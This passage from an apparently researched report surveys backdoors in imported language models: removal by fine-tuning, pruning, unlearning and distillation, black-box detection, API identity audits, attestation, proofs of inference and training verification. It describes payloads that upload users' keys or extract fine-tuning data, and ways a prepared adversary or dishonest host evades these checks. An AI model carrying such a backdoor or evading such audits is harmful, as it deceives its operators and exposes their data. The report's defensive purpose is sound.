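In more recent tests, the effect of clean training ranges from none to a large reduction in ASR. Khilar trained the 17 backdoored models for one full pass through a clean dataset, and their mean ASR was still 0.99. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean web text as a control, and this did not reduce the ASR either.

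Zhan and colleagues saw a much larger effect from longer training on the model's intended task. Their coding agents had a backdoor that uploads a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server when a certain comment appears in the code. Acting as a customer, the team fine-tuned the agents on successful solutions to programming problems, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded solving such problems. The ordinary backdoors began with an attack success rate of 100%.

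The team also played a prepared adversary, who trains the model before release so that the backdoor will survive. This adversary knows what kind of work the customer's agent will do but has never seen the customer's data. The extra training strengthens the backdoor and adjusts the weights so that the product of the two gradients is no longer negative. The remaining ASR was:

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
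| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in ASR, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. In another test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the ASR of the 30-billion model's ordinary backdoor rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the test used 100 prompts, so chance could easily explain the rise. Continuing the fine-tuning on the same data further reduced the ASR of the 7-billion model's backdoor but did not eliminate it.

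A low ASR can still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the payload appears 7% of the time and the attacker puts the comment in 50 files that the agent reads, the chance of at least one upload is about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent.

However, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before Zhan's team planted the backdoor and only 20 afterward. A customer would probably notice such poor performance. The team did not show that a backdoor can be this persistent in a model that still performs well.

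### Removing parts of the model

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights or components. If a backdoor depends on a few components while general ability is spread across the whole model, pruning should destroy the backdoor first. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their ToxScreen models.

It partly worked against backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words, cut the average ASR from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. In both cases the models lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is a large loss for an importer. The ASR may also have fallen partly because a damaged model gives less useful answers to harmful requests.

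For backdoors that make the model's tone strongly negative, the same amount of pruning reduced the ASR from 46% to about 26% and the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing would score 0.25, so general ability declined about as much as the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the model, the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, even though the MMLU score was no better than guessing. The language model used to classify tone may have labeled some of the broken output as negative. Even so, pruning offers no general way to remove a backdoor of unknown type.

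From 2022, TrojAI also worked on repairing models. Its final report distinguishes between rejecting suspicious inputs, purifying inputs and correcting the model itself. Model correction tries to disable the trigger by changing the weights, while affecting the model's accuracy as little as possible. Preserving accuracy matters because making the model useless would also reduce the ASR to zero. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but that removing it completely without harming normal performance is still unsolved.

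### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

In some newer methods, the defender plants a backdoor with a trigger it knows, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor affects others. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The payloads were switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and announcing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect on the other backdoors.

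In the 8-billion Llama model, removing any one of the backdoors for German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the one for French, but removing the one for "BOB" barely affected it. The backdoors for the two fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly, and in all the models they mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that removal carries over when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. An importer that doesn't know the payload can't tell which known backdoor would be similar enough. The supplier's backdoor might also differ more from the importer's than these eight differed from one another, since all eight had the same type of trigger.

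*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a removal method called Locphylax. Lin and colleagues observed that when a defender plants known backdoors in a compromised model, the known and unknown ones cluster together in the model's internal representations. Locphylax first plants backdoors to produce this clustering, then fine-tunes the model to respond normally to the known triggers. The defender doesn't need to know the original trigger. They report an average ASR of 4.41% afterwards, with clean accuracy and usefulness within 0.5% of the original model's.

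*Backdoor Collapse* tested its method on backdoors planted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This variety is a strength, but the method depends on the unknown backdoor joining the cluster. A prepared adversary could try to prevent this when training the model.

A rival method did not reproduce Locphylax's low figure. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, ran Locphylax on three models with backdoors of their own and found that an ASR of 13% to 27% remained. BackFlush itself reduced the ASR to about 1%. Instead of a second backdoor, it teaches the model some harmless extra material, science questions in the tests, and then makes it unlearn them. If h₀ is the model's internal representation of this material at the start of the unlearning, and h is the current one, the unlearning minimises:

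loss = 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore 2 at the start and reaches 0 when the representation has completely reversed. The model also trains on ordinary questions throughout so that it doesn't lose its other abilities.

The method relies on more than its description as "knowledge-free" suggests. The ordinary questions came from the same public dataset that Rachapudi's team had mixed with the poisoned examples to plant the backdoors. An importer would not normally know which clean data a planter had used. BackFlush's detection step also tests whether a model needs cleaning by comparing how easily it and a clean model learn a new backdoor. An importer of a foreign foundation model has no clean model for that comparison.

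Rachapudi and colleagues did not test BackFlush against a prepared adversary. Their paper is also inconsistent about the size of two of the three models they tested. The text describes them as having about 1 billion parameters, but the results table lists versions with 7 and 8 billion. An importer should therefore treat the 1% figure with caution until somebody else reproduces it.

### Distilling the model into a new one

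An importer could also avoid using the suspect model by training a different one to imitate its answers. In this process, called distillation, the suspect model is the teacher and the other model is the student. If the student has no hidden trigger at the start and the importer chooses prompts that don't contain the teacher's trigger, the payload won't appear in the student's training data.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that distillation stops ordinary backdoors. They used a public set of instructions to distill six backdoored Llama 2 models into clean students. When the trigger was present, the teachers answered between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, while every student answered fewer than 6%.

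The same team then acted as a prepared adversary. Its trigger combined several common words that rarely appear together. Each word on its own slightly raised the probability of the payload. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its words, so they picked up the association even though the full trigger hardly ever appeared. The ASR in the students reached about 60%, while most students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers roughly 10% of the time. The adversary didn't need to know exactly which prompts the importer would use. Training the student only on the teacher's written answers would presumably pass on less of the backdoor, but De Muri and colleagues studied students that learn from the probabilities.

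Using someone else's prompts adds another risk. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied distillation with a trigger in 5% of the prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the instruction, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples, without a teacher. An importer should therefore not rely on the supplier's prompts and answers, even if it trusts the student model.

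Distillation may also preserve behaviour that nobody planted as a backdoor, such as the biases that DeepSeek-R1 shares with the smaller model trained on its answers. The student is usually a smaller model, so the importer loses some of the ability it wanted from the foreign model.

### The supplier may be able to recover the importer's data

Fine-tuning a suspect model can also expose the importer's data, which may be confidential. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, showed that the supplier of a base model can plant a backdoor that later reveals the queries a customer used to fine-tune the model. The supplier only needs to be able to prompt the customer's finished model and read its answers.

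The team tested four base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a realistic setting, where the supplier knew nothing about the customer's data, it recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word. When it knew the opening words of the queries, the figure rose to 94.9%. The backdoor did not show up on MMLU, a standard benchmark, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.3% with or without it.

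This backdoor steals whatever data the customer adds to the model, so fine-tuning supplies the data to steal instead of removing the backdoor. A ministry that fine-tuned a model on citizens' enquiries and then offered it as a public chatbot would give the supplier the access it needs to extract them. Keeping the model on an internal network would block an outside supplier, but not an accomplice on the staff.

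Zhang and colleagues tried three defences: checking whether the model was suspiciously good at repeating its training queries, fine-tuning for longer, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can memorise about any one example. None worked well without making the model much less useful. They trace the problem to some popular training software, which by default trains the model to predict the customer's queries as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should reduce the risk, although answers can contain confidential information too.

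### Why a lower attack success rate does not certify removal

Researchers could measure how much a method lowered the ASR because they knew the triggers. An importer that doesn't know the trigger has to measure something else.

An importer could guess what the trigger looks like and train the model to behave normally on its guesses. If it suspects a trigger that mentions a ministry, it could train on hundreds of such phrases, and the payload might then stop appearing after any of them. But if the real trigger is the ministry's name together with a particular file path, the training may only have taught the model to produce the payload when both are present. The importer would measure a payload rate of zero while the backdoor still worked, and the backdoor would be harder to find with a scanner that relies on partial triggers.

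The importer could instead plant backdoors in copies of the model and try the removal method on them, but the success rate would apply only to backdoors of the same kind. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the same fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 20% for an ordinary backdoor and 74% for a prepared one in models of the same size. An importer that had tested only ordinary backdoors would have badly overestimated its protection against prepared ones.

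Suppose again that 5% of models have a backdoor, and that half of these backdoors come from prepared adversaries. A method that removed every ordinary backdoor but none from prepared adversaries would reduce the share of models with a working backdoor from 5% to 2.5%. If the importer tested the method only on ordinary backdoors, it would measure a success rate of 100%.

Even when the trigger is known, an attack success rate of zero shows only that the backdoor is inactive in the current version of the model. In the replication, the backdoor came back when models that had been trained to talk like pirates learned to talk normally again. A ministry that keeps fine-tuning its model would need to repeat the measurement with the trigger after each update.

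## What can be checked when the model is reached only through an API?

Except for distillation, all the removal methods in the previous section require the weights. An importer with only API access has to judge the model by its answers.

### What the examiner loses

Without the weights, an examiner cannot read internal values, which rules out probes and the attention measurements in Microsoft's scanner. The examiner also cannot compute gradients to guide a search for the trigger, and sees only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what eleven providers offered in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. BAIT needs these probabilities, so it could not run on those three services. Providers can also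 withdraw such features, as several did after researchers used one to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities.

API access also limits the number of queries. The single-token search by Hughes and colleagues took 3.6 million answers per model. On a commercial service, an examiner running such a search would face rate limits and charges, and the supplier could monitor the search.

The examiner also can't be certain that the supplier is serving the same model that was tested. This problem applies to American suppliers at least as much as to Chinese ones, since in Cai's list DeepSeek offered open models but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

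### A trigger in the server's code

The supplier of a hosted model can tell which account sent a request, roughly where it came from and what day it is. With a few lines of code, the supplier could add a hidden instruction to every request from a ministry's account, or send those requests to a different model, even if the original model's weights contain no hidden trigger. The effect on the customer would be the same as a backdoor's, but the trigger would be outside the prompt, so an examiner could try every possible prompt from a test account and find nothing. The supplier could also switch the rule on after the tests and off again later.

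Cai and colleagues describe a related trick for saving money, in which the server recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, while a cheaper model answers everything else.

An examiner can make this harder by sending tests from the ministry's real account, at normal hours, in the form of real tasks. It can also send the same prompts from an unconnected account in another country and compare the answers. A difference would need an explanation but could be innocent, since services may follow different rules in different regions. If the answers match, the examiner has ruled out only a rule that treated the two accounts differently on those prompts at the time of the test.

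A supplier might offer only an API to avoid inspection. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) assumes an attacker who does this. Queries provably cannot find some triggers in a model's weights, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed for classifiers with a construction based on digital signatures.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Some detection methods need only text. ICLScan is one, but its user must already know the payload. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a simpler method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They sent a model an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then sent its answer back as the next message, and repeated this up to ten times. They did this with 20 opening messages on each of six backdoored models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, and on clean versions of the same models.

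The method found backdoors in five of the six models. Of the 120 combinations of model and opening message, 23 (19.2%) produced a payload. Sending the same message ten times, without feeding anything back, worked for only one combination.

All 20 opening messages missed the backdoor in Gemma-3. If each message had an independent 19.2% chance of success, the probability of this would be (1 − 0.192)²⁰, or about 1.4%, for a given model and about 8% for at least one of six models, so this result alone could be bad luck. But the number of successful messages ranged from 0 to 10 out of 20 across the models, far too wide a spread for independent tries at the same rate. Success evidently depends on the model, and more opening messages may not help with a model like Gemma-3.

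The reported precision of 92.0% means that 23 of 25 alarms came from backdoored models. The result looks weaker when counted by model. If one alarm were enough to reject a model, the method would have rejected five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. The clean version of Llama-3.2 triggered two alarms, while the backdoored version triggered only one. Both false alarms came from a keyword check that flagged harmless mentions of surveillance. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five backdoored models, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so it needs a new test.

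The experiment's design also made the backdoors easy to find. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 80% contained a trigger, so a model continuing from its own output soon writes something like a trigger, and its next answer contains the payload. One conversation began with "What is Python?" and reached a request for database credentials at the eighth step. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% but did not test them. The payloads were fixed labels that the examiner knew to look for. The experiment queried open models as black boxes, without the filters and hidden instructions of a commercial service.

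Other black-box methods check for triggered inputs while a model is in use, as the probes described earlier do. *ConfGuard* (2025) needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step.

### Comparing the service with a reference copy

A ministry may examine the weights of an open model and then pay a company to run it. It would then want to know whether the company really runs those weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question: do answers from the service and answers from a reference copy come from the same distribution? Their test estimates:

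D = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference copy to the same prompt, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two reference answers agree at 12 positions, two service answers agree at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 9. Then D = 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to 0. To find out whether 8 could be due to chance, the examiner repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates D.

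With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect watermarks or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If a hosting company planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, the test might therefore detect the change using prompts without the trigger, unless the company trained the model to avoid this.

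In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 served something different from the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Quantisation or badly implemented settings could explain such differences, so a failed test is not evidence of sabotage.

The test can be used on closed models because an examiner can compare two accounts, or the same account at two times, without access to the weights. This comparison can show only that the service differs between accounts or has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers with the official service and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the real one's. It warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

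### Where identity tests fail

Cai and colleagues tried several identity tests against a dishonest provider:

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantised copies from originals, scoring about 50%.
- Asking the model who it is fails if a hidden instruction gives it another name.
- Exact comparison fails even with honest providers. With randomness switched off, 100 answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy.
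- Model equality testing lost nearly all its power when the provider substituted a quantised model for only 20% of the answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether an API serves the same model as a local copy. Because providers may reroute suspicious queries, the test avoids recognisable query patterns. It checks where each API answer ranks among answers from the local copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

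Honest providers also change settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this. It scores each answer by how surprising it is to the reference model:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

The surprise s_t is the negative logarithm of the probability the reference model gives token t, H_t is its expected value, and σ_t² is its variance. If an answer has 100 tokens, each 0.6 more surprising than expected, and σ_t is always 1.5, then z = (100 × 0.6)/(1.5 × √100) = 60/15 = 4. The method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

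Each audit took 200 requests and cost under $0.16 in API charges. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of 26 honest services. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Zhu's test and model equality testing, adapted to the same range of honest settings, had no statistical power in the comparisons made.

The one substitute that almost always escaped detection was the previous release of the Qwen model under test, served from the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected it when it answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%. A supplier could quietly answer some requests with an older version and go undetected.

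These figures assume that the server substitutes another model at random. If it does so only when a condition holds, and one request in 10,000 meets that condition, an audit of 200 requests has only a 2% chance of including such a request. But this method needs just one answer per prompt, so a ministry with the reference weights could presumably score the answers it receives in its daily work instead of sending separate tests that the supplier might recognise.

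### Hardware attestation

Identity tests infer what a server is running from its answers, while attestation gets evidence from the server's hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware measures the software and weights loaded there and signs the result, which the customer compares with the expected measurement. If the measurement covers all the server code, and the customer can read that code, attestation also addresses server-side triggers.

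The protection slows the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. Throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The organisational conditions are harder to meet. The supplier has to offer attestation, use open-source server software and publish measurements of the weights.

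The customer also has to trust the chip maker. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because a foreign supplier, or its government, has physical access to the machines.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference does not rely on trusted hardware. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights W without necessarily revealing them. With an answer y it then sends a proof that:

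y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's computation, x is the prompt and r is the random seed. If anyone changed the weights or the answer, the proof would fail.

Until recently, such proofs were impractically slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model, and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

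Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the answer by default. Solberg's system covers the whole answer, including the random choices, but does not keep the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to cover closed commercial services with their hidden prompts, but has so far reported full proving times only for a very small model.

| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Weights stay secret |
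| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one test case | Yes |

The 59-second figure comes from *Maverick* (2026), which describes an approach that needs less computation, where the customer's computer checks the server's matrix multiplications as they arrive. The server does no extra work, and the customer stores 3.3 GB instead of the model's 400 GB. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proofs that take milliseconds but rest on weaker assumptions than full cryptographic proofs.

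Proving the answer to a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents. A ministry with 100,000 such requests a day would pay $6,400 a day to prove every answer, or $64 to prove a random 1%. If the supplier could not predict which answers it would have to prove, 300 altered answers would all go undetected only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But a single altered answer would go undetected 99% of the time, and one may be enough for a backdoor.

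The supplier must also serve the exact version of the model that the proof describes. Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its outputs. For Qwen2.5, the most likely next token matches the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. An importer that scanned the original weights would need to repeat its behavioural tests on the converted version.

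### Why a valid proof does not show clean weights

A proof that y = F(W, x, r) does not show that the weights W are free of backdoors. If W contains a backdoor and the prompt x contains its trigger, the model outputs the payload as y, and the supplier can still prove the equation because W does compute that payload. Attestation has the same limit. It confirms which file the server loaded, but that file may contain a backdoor.

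Both techniques are still useful alongside an inspection. If an importer has examined an open model, a proof or attestation shows that the hosted service runs the same weights. For a closed model, an inspector could examine the weights on the supplier's premises and record the commitment, so the supplier couldn't substitute other weights later. A proof also preserves evidence, because if a payload appears in an answer, the supplier can't blame a reseller or an intruder for altering the text.

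### Requiring servers inside the country

A state could instead make local hosting a condition of purchase. How much it gains depends on who runs the servers:

| Arrangement | Who controls the server code | Can the state inspect the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's servers abroad | Supplier | No |
| Supplier's servers inside the country | Supplier | No |
| State's servers, with sealed weights | State, outside the sealed part | No |
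| State's servers, with open weights | State | Yes |

Hosting the supplier's servers inside the importing state gives that state legal authority over the building and the staff. But the supplier still writes the code, so it can still make the server treat one account differently.

The state can check and control much more when it runs the servers itself. It can freeze the version it tested, refuse updates until it has tested those too, and query the model as often as its hardware allows. It can set the clock to next year or pretend to be any ministry, and see whether the answers change. It can also cut the servers off from the internet, which would stop a payload from sending files to an outside address. Disconnecting the servers would not disable a backdoor in the weights, and insecure code written by the model would still reach the ministry's systems.

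The hardware requirements are substantial, but a state could meet them. Pogorelec reports that the comparison for FlashProve used Llama 4 Maverick running on eight H100 chips. DeepSeek-R1 would need more than eight 80 GB chips at one byte per parameter, because its weights alone would exceed their combined 640 GB of memory.

A supplier of a closed model may refuse to send its weights abroad for fear of theft. Attestation could help protect against this. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the supplier would release the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. According to noze, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a scheme of this kind in June 2025 and called it "just a sketch". The state would control the building, the network and the version in use, but could still examine the model only through its answers.

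## Could the supplier prove that nothing was planted?

Every method so far examines a finished model. An importer could instead check how the supplier made it. If the supplier can show which data and code produced the weights, a trigger can come only from the data, the code or a step missing from the supplier's account.

### Training transcripts

Training is a calculation, so somebody else can in principle repeat it. Repeating all of it would cost as much as training the model, so researchers look for ways to check a part. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that the supplier hand over a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). The check has four steps:

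1. Before training, the supplier fixes the data and the code and computes a random seed from the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the supplier saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment, for example every 1,000 steps.
3. Afterwards the verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the data order follow from it.
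4. The verifier picks segments at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The seed is:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

The d's are the training examples, ∘ joins values, and r is a number the supplier picks. H is a cryptographic hash, which turns any file into a short value that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. If the supplier later swaps one document in its account of the training data, the seed changes, and so does the data order, which then no longer fits the checkpoints.

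In the last step, the verifier divides the gap between its own result and the supplier's checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the result and the checkpoint are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less computation and covers every segment. A model predicts text unusually well for a short time after training on it, so each checkpoint should predict its own segment's text unusually well. Running this test on 1% of the data added 1.3% to the computation used for training, and it exposed fake checkpoints in a 124-million-parameter model. Re-running a segment can reveal undeclared data, but this test cannot, because the verifier doesn't know which text to try.

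Each segment must also start from the weights where the previous one ended, and the last must produce the delivered model. Otherwise, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck*, a supplier could commit to segments from one training run and deliver the model from another.

Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions of data and small changes to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes, so nobody can specify that data in advance. DeepSeek-R1 got much of its reasoning ability from that kind of training.

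### How many segments to check

If the supplier altered a share s of the segments and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every altered one is:

(1 − s)ᵏ

If 1% of the training segments were altered and the verifier repeated 300 chosen at random, the chance of missing every altered segment would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a run of 100,000 segments, the verifier would have repeated only 0.3% of the training.

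But a planter may need to alter far fewer than 1%. The following table assumes a run with many thousands of segments:

| Segments altered | Share of the run to repeat for a 95% chance of catching one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents, totalling about 420,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor. Choi's team trained its model on 491,520 tokens per step, so all the poison would have fitted into one of the 18,000 steps. A backdoor planted in one step might be weaker than one planted over the whole run, but the supplier can test its strength before releasing the model.

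Nguyen and colleagues calculate that their check, which repeats ten segments of the training run, would catch a single tampered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time. They add that the verifier must keep its choice of segments secret until the supplier has committed to the whole run. If the verifier reveals its choices during training, a supplier that has seen the last choice can fake the rest of the run without risk of detection.

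In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) made this kind of checking practical for larger models. Their software records a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every update, then replays 1% of the updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When they trained the largest model across two chips, the software added at most 19% to the training time. It almost always detected substituted data at the rates earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The fingerprints also make it hard to edit the weights between updates without leaving evidence.

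However, Liu and Sharma spread the substitutions evenly over the run. If a supplier confined them to one update, replaying 1% of updates would catch them 1% of the time. The replay also runs on the supplier's machines, controlled by a scrambled program that Liu and Sharma assume the supplier cannot forge or alter. An importer worried about a foreign intelligence service has less reason to assume that.

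### Why honest runs disagree

Two honest runs of the same segment can end with slightly different weights because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and *Verde* (2025) describes how different chips combine them in different orders.

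A verifier therefore has to tolerate some error, and someone planting a trigger can keep their changes within that tolerance. In one of the image networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the verifier had to accept errors of up to 65% of the distance the weights moved. A training segment passed verification even though the trainer had skipped the last 15 of its 50 steps.

Researchers have made progress on this. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and add, which lets them reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model whose pretraining anyone can audit step by step on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or Apple computers.

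Suppliers can also make training exactly repeatable from the start. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that this slows training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight chips. One common way of splitting a larger model across chips still causes much bigger slowdowns. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training software is already deterministic from end to end, so an outsider could repeat a segment of the training exactly if DeepSeek handed over the data, code and checkpoints.

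The outsider would also need machines with enough memory. One copy of the weights of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes about 810 GB, and repeating a training step requires several times that much.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could in theory cover every step of training without revealing the data or the weights, but it is far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes per training step for a small image network. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps would take about half a year.

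Their own system proves how well a model scores on texts chosen by an auditor, which is easier. The supplier commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, then proves the committed model's score on them. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. For hidden triggers, this amounts to a behavioural test with secret weights, so it finds a backdoor only if the auditor's texts happen to contain the trigger.

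Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the supplier prove only randomly chosen parts of the training. The supplier would commit to its data, starting weights and architecture beforehand and publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. The auditor's devices would record the traffic between the supplier's machines so that the supplier could not invent a training run. In June 2026, they estimated that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable prototype was about 36 months away. Because the method relies on sampling, it would probably miss a backdoor confined to a few steps. It also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), and DeepSeek-R1 involves both.

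### Public randomness

A supplier can plant some of the provably undetectable backdoors described earlier, such as the cosine construction and the planted collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues, by changing only the random numbers used in otherwise honest training. A supplier that cannot choose these numbers cannot plant such a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure that the random numbers used in training are properly drawn. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can generate them together. In a simple version of joint generation, each party first publishes a hash of a secret number and then reveals the number, and the parties combine all the numbers into a seed. The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose its number at random and nobody can back out after seeing the others' numbers. The supplier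 could also use a public source, such as the random value that NIST publishes every minute, if it commits to its data and code before the value appears.

Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the data, which removes most of the supplier's freedom. The supplier can still try about four billion values of r, far too few to produce the special structure these backdoors need.

The verifier must also confirm that the training software uses the agreed seed everywhere. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) reports insecure handling of seeds in machine-learning software. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit, which is that such checks help a client that specifies the training and rents somebody else's computers. An importer buying a finished model lets the supplier choose the data and architecture, and either could contain a backdoor. Public randomness would therefore take very little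 effort to add, but the gap it would close matters mainly in theory.

### Fully open models

Some developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did so for OLMo 3, which it released in November 2025 with up to 32 billion parameters. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Apertus comes with the scripts that assemble its training data from public collections.

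An importer can check several things in such a model that it cannot check in an ordinary open-weight model:

- It can search the training data for its ministries' names, and for commands or insecure code that appear near them.
- It can read the fine-tuning examples to see whether anyone paired particular customers with bad code. Nobody outside DeepSeek can do this for R1, which is why the cause of its weaker code for Tibet remains in dispute.
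- It can compare checkpoints from before and after a stage of training, which provides the reference model that other foundation models lack.
- It can train a small model with and without a suspicious group of documents and see whether they plant anything.

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. The importer still has to repeat some of the training, and the limits of sampling apply again.

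Even a perfect transcript shows only which data the supplier used. A dishonest supplier can declare its poisoned documents and rely on nobody noticing them. OLMo 3's main pretraining data contains about six trillion tokens, or roughly six billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Someone who read a million of these documents, chosen at random, would have about a 4% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet outside data and models.

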